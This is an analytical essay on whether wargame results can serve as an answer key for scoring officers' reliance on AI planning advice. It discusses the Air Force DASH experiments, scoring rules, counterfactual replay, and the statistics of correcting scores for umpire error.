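# Wargame Outcomes as Ground Truth for Scoring Reliance on AI Advice

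## Why scoring reliance on AI requires a known outcome

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for the opposing sides of an imagined conflict and then deal with the results. Armies have trained officers this way since Prussia took up the practice in the 1820s. Some of that training now has to cover AI systems that recommend plans, because officers who work with these systems must judge when to follow the advice. People can learn this judgment from feedback if someone can tell them afterwards whether they judged well, which is seldom possible in real wars. Wargames are an obvious alternative because they nearly always end in some result, but people and software produce that result, and informed people can dispute it.

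A good outcome in a wargame doesn't by itself show that a trainee was right to accept an AI's advice. Suppose a brigade in a training game has to cross a river, and the AI aid (the system whose advice the trainee may accept or override) recommends the northern of two crossing sites. A major on the brigade staff accepts. Two turns later the umpire announces that the brigade is across with light losses, and the instructor marks the major's decision as correct. But the brigade might have crossed with fewer losses at the southern site, which nobody tried. Another umpire might have judged the enemy's artillery more effective and stopped the lead battalion in the water. Or the advice may have been poor and the brigade succeeded through a lucky die roll. The instructor has judged how well the major evaluates AI advice from a single simulated crossing.

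Historians face a related problem when judging real commanders. Carafano (2021), in *Memorial Day Questions*, argued that a fair evaluation must consider only what the decision-maker knew. By that standard, a crossing could fail and still have been the right choice, so even a perfectly trustworthy result would not settle whether the decision was sound.

### Reliance and the answer key

Reliance means acting on an AI system's advice. It is appropriate when the major being trained accepts good advice or overrides bad advice. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and overriding good advice is under-reliance. Software can log whether the major accepted or overrode the advice, but not whether the advice was good. To score the decision, the trainer also needs an answer key, or ground truth, that records what was right.

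Scoring an officer's reliance on AI advice requires a key that shows whether each recommendation was good. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations, accepts 80 and overrides 20. Without a key, the share of appropriate decisions could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If the trainer knows from earlier tests that 80 of the 100 recommendations are good, but not which ones, the share could still be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. It is 100 percent if the officer accepted exactly the 80 good recommendations, and 60 percent if all 20 overrides fell on good advice, because the officer then also accepted all 20 bad recommendations. The aid's overall accuracy therefore cannot replace the key. Neither can the acceptance rate, because an officer who starts accepting fewer recommendations has become warier but not necessarily a better judge of them.

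A trainer can also ask how sure the officer is. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Someone who often says 0.8 should be right about 80 percent of those times. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. An officer who is right 80 percent of the time and says 0.8 each time averages 0.16. Claiming 0.95 each time would worsen the average to about 0.18, and saying 0.5 would give 0.25 whatever happens. The outcomes come from the answer key, so a wrong entry can change a score of 0.04 to 0.64, and the officer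 who receives the score cannot see why.

### The case for using games

Adjudication is the business of deciding what the players' moves achieve. Whoever does it is the umpire, whether a person, a panel or a language model, and each decision about the result of one move is a ruling. Four kinds of exercise handle the matter differently:

- In a seminar game, the players work through the situation in structured discussion and experts judge the results.
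- In a matrix game, players argue for and against an action's success, and the arguments set its odds.
- In a computer-adjudicated game, a combat model (equations or software that turn forces, weapons and terrain into losses and movement) calculates the results.
- In a fixed-answer scenario, the designers settle the correct answer before anyone plays.

The best reason for scoring officers on games is that games can provide many more decisions to score than war does. If an officer judges advice correctly 75 percent of the time, a score from 20 independent decisions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a decent judge from a good one. With 200 decisions, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Few officers will make even 20 comparable wartime decisions on an AI system's advice with results that anyone can establish. In war, we can also see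 only the results of the course the commander took, whereas players can return to the same decision in a game and try another course. Carafano's requirement is also easier to meet in a game, because the people running it hand out the information and can record what each player knew.

Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, described Global 21, a US Naval War College game in which more than 700 participants played through nine 20-hour days. Modeling and simulation were central to its adjudication, and they credited these methods with increasing the "fidelity and accuracy of combat outcomes". They wrote that the game's objectives required this accuracy because the results had to support the players' decisions and yield information applicable to real situations. Test firings can check a model's figure for a missile's range, but nobody can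 check in the same way whether the fleet would have won, because the battle never took place.

Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reported plans for US Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The players also get a review tool with a large language model to use after the action. The AI is an opponent and later a commentator, not an adviser whose recommendation an officer may refuse. Still, adding an adviser would probably be easy, and the players' choices and results would then look very much like data on reliance.

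Such data would fill a real gap. The US Army has spent several years trying out generative AI in planning events and command exercises, yet Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, called its true impact on human thinking and decision-making unexplored. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argued that the military should shift its focus from the model's reliability to the "cognitive fit" of people and machines working as a team, including how they adapt under uncertainty. A team may adapt well over a week while getting single decisions wrong, which could be a reason to distrust any tally of right and wrong acceptances. Focusing on the team makes the answer key harder to write, but anyone who says that one team adapts better than another still has to point to a better result, and in peacetime that result will usually come from an exercise.

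### Game results and promotion

Performance in exercises is also starting to count toward promotion. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, an assessment for colonels and Navy captains whom the services are considering for a first star. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*, explained that selection had until then rested on career records such as performance reports and command assignments. The evaluation tests how officers make decisions about a military problem under pressure. *Pentagon to require testing for generals before promotion* (Human Events, 2026), which took some of its details from Fox News, describes six versions, one for each service branch and one for the Joint Staff, ranging from online simulations to in-person wargames. The evaluation supplements the existing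 criteria starting with the fiscal 2027 promotion cycle.

The way the Army selects generals helps explain the evaluation's appeal. Sullivan's *How Do You Pick a Good General?* (2026) described selection as a product of "talent, timing, and tribes": a strong file gets an officer considered, the year's vacancies and rivals matter a good deal, and the final choice tends to favor someone whom board members know or a powerful advocate supports. Benjamin Jensen had proposed a year earlier that generals compete in wargames and that the results inform their promotion. Hegseth called the evaluation "an objective equalizer", and Vandergriff's *Revamping the Military Promotion and Personnel System* presented it as a vindication of earlier proposals for wargame-based screening.

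Sullivan replies that a more objective process can end up "measuring the wrong thing more precisely". Sullivan's worry is about scope, since generals do much besides fight, but a narrower version applies to the fighting itself. An exercise may be fair, giving every officer the same problem and the same rules, and still have rules that reward a plan that would fail in the field.

The published accounts do not make clear how the evaluation turns performance into a score. In a memo of May 28, 2026, the Pentagon's personnel chief, Anthony Tata, set up a planning team to develop the evaluation and named the skills to assess: operational analysis, communications and decision-making. The Pentagon gave Task & Purpose no further information about that memo. Asked about a separate Hegseth memo on promotion criteria, an official told the outlet that no new metrics were available. Stars and Stripes (2026)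 reported in June that it was still unclear whether the promised "data-driven" metric would build on the existing rules for joint experience or create a separate standard. By September there was a guiding question, which Human Events gives as whether the officer can analyze the fight, communicate a plan, adapt against an enemy and make the decisions needed to win. That question leaves open whether winning the game earns points or whether assessors grade the reasoning regardless of the result.

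Neither Tata's memo, as Task & Purpose reported it, nor Hegseth's announcement, as Human Events relayed it, mentions reliance on AI. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of a report in The Hill, comes closest by listing "AI-enabled evaluations" among the formats. That AI might grade the officer, play the enemy or give advice, so citing the evaluation as a case of the US military scoring reliance would be a mistake. The evaluation is still relevant because once exercises affect promotion, officers have a reason to learn what umpires reward. If the military later decided to score officers' use of AI, any faults in the adjudication would carry over to those scores.

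### The argument against the outcome as a key

The doubt about the major's river crossing generalizes into an argument with three premises:

1. Scored feedback on reliance needs an answer key that is usually right and independent of the AI aid.
2. The umpire, the combat model and the scenario set a wargame's outcome.
3. These err often enough, or in the same direction as the aid, to mislead.
4. Therefore a wargame's outcome is a weak answer key.

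Under Premise 1, a trainer can tolerate some key errors, meaning cases in which the answer key marks the wrong answer as right, and can calculate how many. The premise also requires the answer key to be independent of the AI's advice. If the instructor settles the river crossing by running the same planning software that produced the recommendation, the software will tend to favor its own northern site, and a major who accepts every recommendation will score well whether the advice is good or terrible.

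Premise 2 is close to a definition of adjudication, and few would deny it. It doesn't invalidate the answer key on its own, because every exam has an author. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, a factual claim that may hold for some rulings and not others. Distance and speed mostly determine whether a fuel convoy can reach the river by dawn, but two experienced colonels can disagree about whether the defenders on the far bank would break and run. If some rulings are much more reliable than others, the conclusion cannot apply equally to all wargames, and a trainer might still be able to use part of the answer key by scoring only the reliable rulings.

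Premise 3 also covers two faults that need different treatment. Averaging over repeated games reduces random differences between umpires, but it does not remove a bias they share. An article in War on the Rocks compares games run by language models to a butcher weighing meat with a thumb on the scale: a hundred weighings of the same steak agree closely and are all too heavy. Repeating a game with human players removes some of their quirks, though never all and at some cost, while every run of a given model has the same biases. In testing terms, such an umpire is reliable, because repeated measurements agree, but not valid, because they do not measure what they should. Only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the bias, and it is not obvious what that would be for a ruling on a war that nobody has fought.

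This argument applies only to scoring. The major's instructor could drop the mark, ask why the northern site looked better and what would have changed the major's mind, and have a useful hour's discussion without an answer key. The lack of an answer key becomes a problem when the mark is recorded as a measure of how well the major uses AI.

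## What AI advice claims and what would show it to be right

Before a trainer can mark AI advice right or wrong, the trainer has to work out what the advice claims, and one message often makes several claims. Suppose the AI aid in the river-crossing game tells the major:

- The enemy's reserve is in the town behind the southern site.
- The bridging trucks can reach the northern site tonight, and the engineers can finish a bridge there before dawn.
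- If the brigade crosses in the south, there is a 70% chance of a counterattack within 12 hours. If it crosses in the north, the chance is 30%.
- Cross in the north.

The message contains a claim about the present, a claim about what is feasible, a forecast and a recommendation. A trainer can check the claims about the reserve and the trucks without playing the game. Playing it once gives a little evidence about the forecast and almost none about the recommendation.

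### Where the enemy is and what the trucks can do

The trainer checks the claim about the reserve against the scenario file, which lists where the exercise designer put it. If the reserve is in a wood 10 km from the town, the AI aid was wrong, whatever happens later at the river.

In *Assessing the Impact of Information Channels on the Understanding of Ground Truth*, Worthan (2012) scored officers on their understanding of a situation without having to decide who would have won the battle. Twelve officers who had run a shift in a command post each worked through two 40-minute scenarios, one with two sources of information and one with six. They wrote situation reports and placed unit symbols on a map, and Worthan measured the accuracy of both. The number of sources made no difference to the officers' understanding.

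Exercise controllers, the people who run a scenario behind the scenes, use "ground truth" as Worthan does, to mean where units really are in the scenario as opposed to where the players think they are. The controllers' record of this cannot be wrong, because they placed the units themselves. But an umpire's announcement that a brigade crossed with light losses is an estimate of what would have happened if a brigade had tried to cross, and it can be wrong. Earth scientists use the phrase more modestly. CEOS's *Ground Truth*, a definition for people who work with satellite data, describes it as another measurement of the same thing, not necessarily more accurate than the satellite's. Trainers would do well to treat an umpire's result the same way, as an estimate that may be wrong.

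The two senses get mixed up as play goes on. In many large exercises the combat model also updates the map that the staff sees. If the model calculates that an air strike destroyed half the reserve, the loss goes into the record. On the next turn, "the reserve has 15 tanks left" is a true statement about the scenario, even if a real strike would have missed. A trainer can fairly score the major on whether the major believed that statement, but the record is not evidence that the air strike was a good idea.

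The claim about the trucks can be checked with arithmetic. Say the northern site is 60 km away and trucks driving without headlights average 20 km/h. The drive takes three hours and the engineers need four more, so if the trucks leave at 9 p.m., the brigade's bridge is ready at 4 a.m., before dawn at 5:30. Other feasibility claims depend on rules. For example, a 70-ton tank cannot cross a bridge with a 60-ton limit.

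Doing these checks before the game is better than inferring the answer from play. An air strike might delay the trucks until 7 a.m. even though the claim that they could arrive in time was sound, and a lenient umpire might allow a timetable that was impossible from the start. The arithmetic still depends on its inputs. If real engineers need six hours instead of the time the scenario assumes, an answer key that is correct for the scenario will be wrong about a real war.

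### Forecasts

Suppose the brigade crosses in the south and the enemy counterattacks six hours later. That fits the 70% forecast, but it would have fitted a 50% forecast nearly as well, because a counterattack is only 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the true chance is 70% as it is if the true chance is 50%. Twelve hours without a counterattack would not have refuted the forecast either, since the AI aid gave that a 30% chance.

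The evidence builds up over many cases, which can come from different scenarios as long as the AI aid gave a 70% chance each time. If counterattacks follow 14 of 20 such forecasts, that result is about 5 times as likely if the true rate is 70% as it is if the true rate is 50%. If they follow 70 of 100, it is about 3,700 times as likely. These ratios assume independent cases, and 20 games against the same enemy commander would not be independent.

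Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If the enemy counterattacks in 70% of a trainer's scenarios, an AI aid that forecasts a 70% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the major tell dangerous crossings from safe ones.

It is also unclear what the 70% refers to. In a wargame, the counterattack usually happens because the person playing the enemy orders it. The forecast then has to mean something like "70 of 100 competent commanders in this position would attack", and the trainer has seen only one of them. Half of the AI aid's forecast was also about the site the brigade did not use, so no single game can test both halves.

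### The plan nobody tried

Even if the umpire's every ruling matched what would have happened in a real battle, the game would not show how the brigade would have fared at the southern site, which it never tried. Suppose the brigade loses 12 vehicles crossing in the north. The advice was good if the brigade would have lost 30 in the south, but bad if it would have lost five.

Let L(N) be the losses from crossing in the north and L(S) the losses from crossing in the south, starting from the same position. Judged by losses, the recommendation is right if L(N) < L(S), but each play of the game gives only one of these numbers. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It also arises in medicine, where a doctor cannot see how a patient who took a drug would have done without it.

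Scoring by outcome can produce a contradiction. Suppose the AI advises two majors, playing separate games from the same position, to cross in the north. One accepts the advice, crosses there with light losses, and gets a mark for correct acceptance. The other overrides it, crosses in the south with light losses, and gets a mark for a correct override. Together, the marks imply that the same recommendation was both good and bad, because the instructor has scored only whether each crossing went well.

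A single play can be enough to judge the advice in extreme cases. If a force loses nothing at the northern crossing, it could not have lost less at the southern one, though this holds only for that play, because luck may have played a part. Suppose a force that crosses in the north loses 10 vehicles nine times in ten and 60 vehicles the tenth time, while one that crosses in the south always loses 20. The north is better on average, with expected losses of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15, but a major who accepts the advice to cross there will still appear to have chosen badly in one game out of ten. A commander who must not lose more than 30 vehicles might reasonably prefer the south, so the best site depends on what matters most to the commander.

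### Replaying from a saved position

The trainer can save the game when the advice arrives, play the northern crossing, then restore the saved position and play the southern one. This gives the missing number and tests the forecast for both sites. Because results vary by chance from run to run, the trainer needs several runs of each plan.

Replay works less well with human players, because a saved file can restore every tank and liter of fuel but not the enemy commander's state of mind. *Developing Situation Awareness Metrics in a Synthetic Battlespace Environment* (Curiel, Anhalt and colleagues, 2005) describes large simulations with human players as unfolding on the fly, through continuous interaction among the forces, much as real warfare does.

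The enemy commander is free to respond differently when the brigade goes south, because that response is part of what makes a plan good or bad. But remembering the game that the trainer has just erased is a problem. A commander who watched the brigade cross in the north knows how many guns it has and how fast its engineers work, and can use this against the southern crossing.

Suppose the brigade would truly lose 12 vehicles in the north and 10 in the south, but loses six more in whichever crossing is played second because the enemy has learned from the first. If the trainer plays the north first, the brigade loses 12 vehicles in the north and 16 in the south, so the north looks better. If the trainer plays the south first, it loses 18 in the north and 10 in the south, so the south looks better. Using a new enemy team for each order and averaging the results gives 15 for the north and 13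 for the south, which recovers the true difference of two. But this works only if the enemy learns equally useful things from both crossings. It also takes twice as many people, and the brigade's own staff will be learning too.

Worthan dealt with a similar problem by writing two scenarios, so that each officer worked under both conditions without repeating a scenario. That is a sensible way to compare workstations, but it would not help with the crossing, where the purpose is to return to the same position.

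Software opponents would make replay much easier, because the trainer can restore them along with the rest of the game. An agent with its memory wiped can face either the northern or the southern crossing without remembering the other. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported that the US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its games. It had earlier asked companies for AI agents to represent "every entity" in a game and play against people or each other. Such agents may not fight like the enemy, however, so a plan that beats them in replay might not beat a real opponent. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, told an audience that "adversaries may think differently than we do" and that the service does not really know how to include the fog of war.

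### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which software helped battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. It called the series DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The results include some striking percentages for the quality of AI plans, but how to interpret them depends on which kind of claim they test.

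DASH 2, held in Las Vegas that July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that developers first watched crews work without software, and that the final runs compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Col. John Ohlund, who led the effort, said that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software's error rates were similar to people's. He said about 70% of one company's recommendations met the standard of "viability and validity", and projected that one fix to the algorithm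 would have raised this above 90%.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, another officer on the program, was more guarded. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI tools produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI's plans were viable and the errors were subtle.

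In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British operators took part. The Air Force's account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports "viability and tactical validity" of 97% for the best AI system and 48% for people. The AI systems took under a minute and the people about 19 minutes.

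The comparison is between the best AI system and human planners in general, and the conditions were hard on the humans. As Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the organizers deliberately gave the planners unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and an hour to work. The planners also had to use unclassified approximations of their normal data. The company behind the 97% had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could read them.

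The Air Force does not appear to have said publicly who judged the plans or by what criteria. Breaking Defense reported only that the Air Force evaluated them. The 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2. It is unclear whether its staff also rated plans, how many plans the DASH 3 percentages cover, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

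Without the criteria, we can only make an informed guess about what "viable" covered. Ohlund said that the AI systems in DASH 3 considered "risk, fuel, time constraints, force packaging, and geospatial routing". Fuel, time and routing are mostly questions of feasibility, which a judge can check with a map and a calculator. Force packaging, meaning which aircraft go together, is partly a question of feasibility and partly one of judgment. A rule can establish that a jammer is compatible with a strike aircraft, but not how many escorts are enough. How much risk to accept is a judgment. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* described the first DASH experiment as concerned with which actions are "possible, permissible and desirable". Those categories would be a useful way to divide a viability score. Calculation can usually establish what is possible, and written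 rules can establish much of what is permissible, but judges could still disagree about what is desirable.

A single part of a plan can contain both a checkable claim and a judgment. The DASH 3 briefing material included each weapon's probability of defeating a given target. If one missile has a 0.7 chance, anyone can check that two independent shots have a 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 chance of at least one success. Whether the increase justifies using a second missile, which the force may need later, is a matter of judgment.

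Many of the errors seem to have concerned feasibility. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude's example of a flawed plan used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which a simple rule would catch. If one fix would have taken the DASH 2 company from 70% to more than 90%, then about two-thirds or more of its failures had a common cause, which sounds more like a missing rule than poor tactical sense. Ohlund attributed the human errors in DASH 3 to people forgetting or misremembering the briefing material.

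The human plans' combined score of 48% could reflect different weaknesses. If 60% of the plans were feasible and judges approved the tactics of 80% of those, the planners mainly need a good checklist. If 80% were feasible and judges approved the tactics of 60% of those, the score is the same, but the planners mainly need better tactics. For the best AI system, a combined score of 97% means that judges faulted the tactics of at most about 3% of its feasible plans. Experienced officers disagree about tactics more often than that, so "tactically valid" was probably a lenient standard, perhaps requiring only that a plan contain no obvious mistake.

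The judges may also have relied on their sense of what a good plan looks like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command and control programs, recommended a similar way to check AI. He said that if the AI's task is narrow, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. This is a reasonable way to catch blunders, but it also penalizes unusual plans that would have worked, which are the plans a staff might most want an AI's help with.

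The DASH 2 and DASH 3 percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. In DASH 3, people also added weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so it is hard to know whether Claude's infrared weapon would have counted as a failure there.

Neither percentage measures whether the AI recommended the best plan. In DASH 2 the two most prolific tools produced roughly 300 solutions per problem, and the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent. A 70% validity rate suggests that about 210 of every 300 would pass, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked solution is better than the one ranked 50th. Ohlund said of AI planning that "many COAs [courses of action] are explored, but only some are executed". The DASH 3 judges seem to have rated plans on paper, since generating a course of action is only one of the Air Force's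 13 steps toward an executable plan. Nothing published suggests that anyone played out the rival plans from the same position.

The experiments did not score reliance either. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and came to trust the system more. The Air Force has not published how often participants accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one. The best system would have produced few such cases to count, because only about three in every hundred of its plans were bad by the judges' standard.

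Later experiments have not filled these gaps. The Air Force combined three kinds of AI tool in May 2026, and Ohlund again spoke of "viable options" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) before the data analysis was finished. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which software gave crews immediate measurements of how they were carrying out the process, but it reports no new viability figures. In the same article, Ohlund said the Air Force is moving toward problems in which people must decide "when there is no perfect answer". Checks of fuel, timing and routes will still catch the plans that cannot work, but judges will need replays or their own opinions to choose among the rest.

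## How errors in the answer key distort a trainee's score

A trainer who replays the river crossing or asks judges to determine the right answer will sometimes enter the wrong one in the key. The trainer can calculate how much these errors distort a trainee's score, and can sometimes correct the score, but only if they know how often the key is wrong.

### Luck and key error

Luck also makes good judgment look bad, but under a suitable scoring rule the better judge still comes out ahead over enough forecasts. Under the Brier score, as the earlier figures showed, an officer who is right 80% of the time does better on average by saying 80% than by saying 95% or 50%. Statisticians call such a rule proper because people get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

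Errors in the answer key do not average out in this way. Suppose the umpire underrates the enemy's readiness, so counterattacks occur in 50% of games, though a real enemy would launch them 70% of the time. A major who forecasts a 70% chance of counterattack averages a Brier score of 0.29 (lower is better), while one who forecasts 50% averages 0.25. After 10,000 games, the worse forecaster still has the better score, and the larger sample has made the trainer more confident in the wrong ranking.

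When the trainer is scoring a recommendation, luck alone can cause errors in the key. In the earlier example, the northern crossing is better on average but does worse than the southern one in one game out of ten. If the trainer plays each crossing once and records the one that did better as the correct answer, the key error rate is 10% even with a perfect umpire.

### Smaller differences between trainees

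The simplest kind of key error is random. Suppose each decision has two options, accept or override, and the key names the wrong one at a rate e, whatever the trainee does. A trainee whose true accuracy is a earns a mark by being right when the key is right, or by being wrong when the key is wrong. The measured accuracy m is therefore

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If the answer key is wrong 25% of the time (e = 0.25), a trainee who is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 60%. Their 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a five-point difference in score, because the formula multiplies any difference in accuracy by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.5, the key is no better than chance, and every trainee scores 50% regardless of accuracy.

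Medical researchers meet the same problem when they test one doctor's diagnoses against another's. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of statistical methods for fallible diagnoses, Walter and Irwig (1988) noted that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, "at least relative to junior students". That assumption biases the estimate of everyone else's errors, and an instructor who treats an umpire's rulings as perfect makes the same mistake.

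A smaller gap takes more decisions to detect. The usual formula for the number each trainee must make is

n = 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two measured accuracies. The 7.85 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For trainees who are truly right 80% and 70% of the time, the formula gives:

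| Key error rate e | 80% trainee scores | 70% trainee scores | Decisions needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 0.10 | 74% | 66% | 510 |
| 0.20 | 68% | 62% | 990 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 60% | 1,470 |
| 0.30 | 62% | 58% | 2,350 |
| 0.40 | 56% | 54% | 9,710 |

If an exercise gives each officer 20 scorable decisions a day, separating these two takes about 15 days with a perfect key and about 74 with a key that has e = 0.25. Few officers will spend that long in scored exercises.

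Using several umpires helps if their mistakes are independent. If three umpires vote on every ruling and each is wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16% of the time, and the number of decisions needed falls from 1,470 to about 730. This is worthwhile when trainees' time is scarcer than umpires'.

### A noisy key teaches hedging

Random key error also changes which forecast earns the best score. Suppose e = 0.2 and a trainee correctly believes that a recommendation has a 90% chance of being good. The key will list it as good with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A forecast of 90% then averages a Brier score of 0.218 and a forecast of 74% averages 0.192, so the trainee scores best by reporting less confidence than they have. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the general rule that errors of this kind multiply the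 distance between each answer's probability and 50% by 1 − 2e.

An instructor who plots this trainee's confidence against the key will see 90% confidence and 74% accuracy, and will probably advise less confidence. Another trainee who reports 74% confidence but is actually right 90% of the time will look perfectly calibrated.

Hedging doesn't change which answer a trainee thinks is more likely, so it need not change their choices when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In war, one is often worse than the other. Suppose accepting bad advice does four times as much harm as overriding good advice. An officer should then accept advice only when more than 80% sure it is good. But with e = 0.2, even a recommendation that is certain to be good will match the key only 80% of the time. An officer who has learned to set their confidence by the key would therefore never be more than 80% sure,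 and would never accept any advice.

### Good advice that the key calls bad

Even if errors in the key are spread evenly across all cases, they make up a much larger share of the cases marked "should have overridden" than of those marked "should have accepted". Suppose an AI aid makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 85% of the time, and the key is wrong in a random 10% of cases. The key then marks 85 of the 850 good recommendations as bad, and correctly marks 135 of the 150 bad ones as bad. Of the 220 cases marked "should have overridden", the aid was right in 85, or about 39%. Of the 780 marked "should have accepted", it was wrong in only 15, or about 2%.

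A trainee with perfect judgment would hear 85 times that they had trusted the aid too much and 15 times that they had trusted it too little. If they took the feedback seriously, they would start overriding good advice.

Better aids make this worse. If the aid were right 97% of the time, the share of the best system's plans that judges passed in the DASH 3 experiment, the same key would wrongly reject 97 good recommendations and correctly reject 27 bad ones. About 78% of the "should have overridden" marks would be false. More than half of these marks are false whenever the aid is right more often than the key, so a trainer who wants to teach officers to catch a very good aid's rare mistakes needs a key that is right even more often than the aid.

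The key can rank trainees in the wrong order if, unlike in the examples so far, it is more likely to err in one direction than the other. If a lenient umpire lets most plans succeed, for example, the key might mark 40% of bad recommendations as good but only 5% of good ones as bad. Suppose the aid is again right 85% of the time. One officer accepts every recommendation and is right in 85% of cases. A second accepts 90% of the good recommendations and overrides 70% of the bad ones, and is right in 87% of cases. Scored against the key, the first officer gets 86.8% and the second 81.2%.

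In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied how to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, when some of its training labels are wrong. They showed that unequal error rates move the threshold at which the best-scoring answer changes. For the lenient umpire, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.4) ≈ 0.18, so an officer who wants good marks should accept any recommendation with more than an 18% chance of being good.

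### Correcting the score

A trainer who knows e can undo the distortion, on average. Let S(p, y) be the ordinary score for a forecast p when the key records y, which is 1 or 0. The corrected score is

[(1 − e)S(p, y) − eS(p, 1 − y)] / (1 − 2e).

The corrected score starts from the score for the recorded answer and subtracts a share of the score for the opposite answer, to allow for the chance that the key is wrong. Suppose the trainee is 90% confident in an answer and the key is wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2). The ordinary Brier score is 0.01 if the key matches the trainee's answer and 0.81 if it does not. The corrected scores are (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81) / 0.6 = −0.257 and (0.8 × 0.81 − 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.6 = 1.077. When the trainee is right, the key matches 80% of the time, so the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, the same score a perfect key would give. Only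 the average is meaningful, since a single corrected score can be negative and a squared error can't.

Natarajan and colleagues proved this result for a general class of scores, including cases where the two error rates differ. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), applied it to people's forecasts and showed that the correction also removes the reward for hedging. Because the lenient umpire rarely marks advice as bad, the correction for unequal rates gives 1.73 points for an override that matches the key and 1.09 for an acceptance that matches it. It deducts 0.73 for an acceptance that contradicts the key and 0.09 for an override that contradicts it. The two officers' averages return to 85% and 87%.

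The correction cannot recover the information that the errors destroyed. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that, for simple right-or-wrong marks with equal error rates, the correction only rescales and shifts the ordinary score. If m is the ordinary score and e is the error rate, the corrected score is (m − e) / (1 − 2e). Trainees stay in the same order, and separating the 80% trainee from the 70% one still takes 1,470 decisions when e = 0.25. Liu and colleagues showed that, when the error rates are equal, the variance of a corrected score includes the factor 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 4 at e = 0.25 and 25 at e = 0.4. For an officer who is right 75% of the time, 200 decisions give a standard error of about 3 points with a perfect key and about 7 points after correction with e = 0.25.

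The correction also assumes that, for a given true answer, the key's errors are unrelated to what the trainee knows or believes. Difficulty alone can break this assumption. Suppose half the decisions are easy and the key never errs on them, while the other half are hard and the key errs on 40%, for an average e of 0.2. Two trainees are both right 80% of the time. One is right on 80% of each half and scores 68%, which is corrected to 80%. The other is right on every easy case and 60% of the hard ones and scores 76%, which is corrected to 93%. The trainer could avoid this by using a separate error rate for each kind of ruling, but would then have to estimate several unknown rates.

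### Finding the error rate from disagreement

One way to look for e is to ask an umpire to rule on the same moves again, some weeks later and without seeing the first rulings. If the umpire errs independently at rate e each time, the two rulings differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement d is therefore

d = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

Solving for e gives e = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2. If the umpire changes 18% of the rulings (d = 0.18), e is 0.1. An error rate of 0.9 would produce the same disagreement, so the trainer has to assume the umpire is right more often than not. The formula also works for two umpires with equal error rates.

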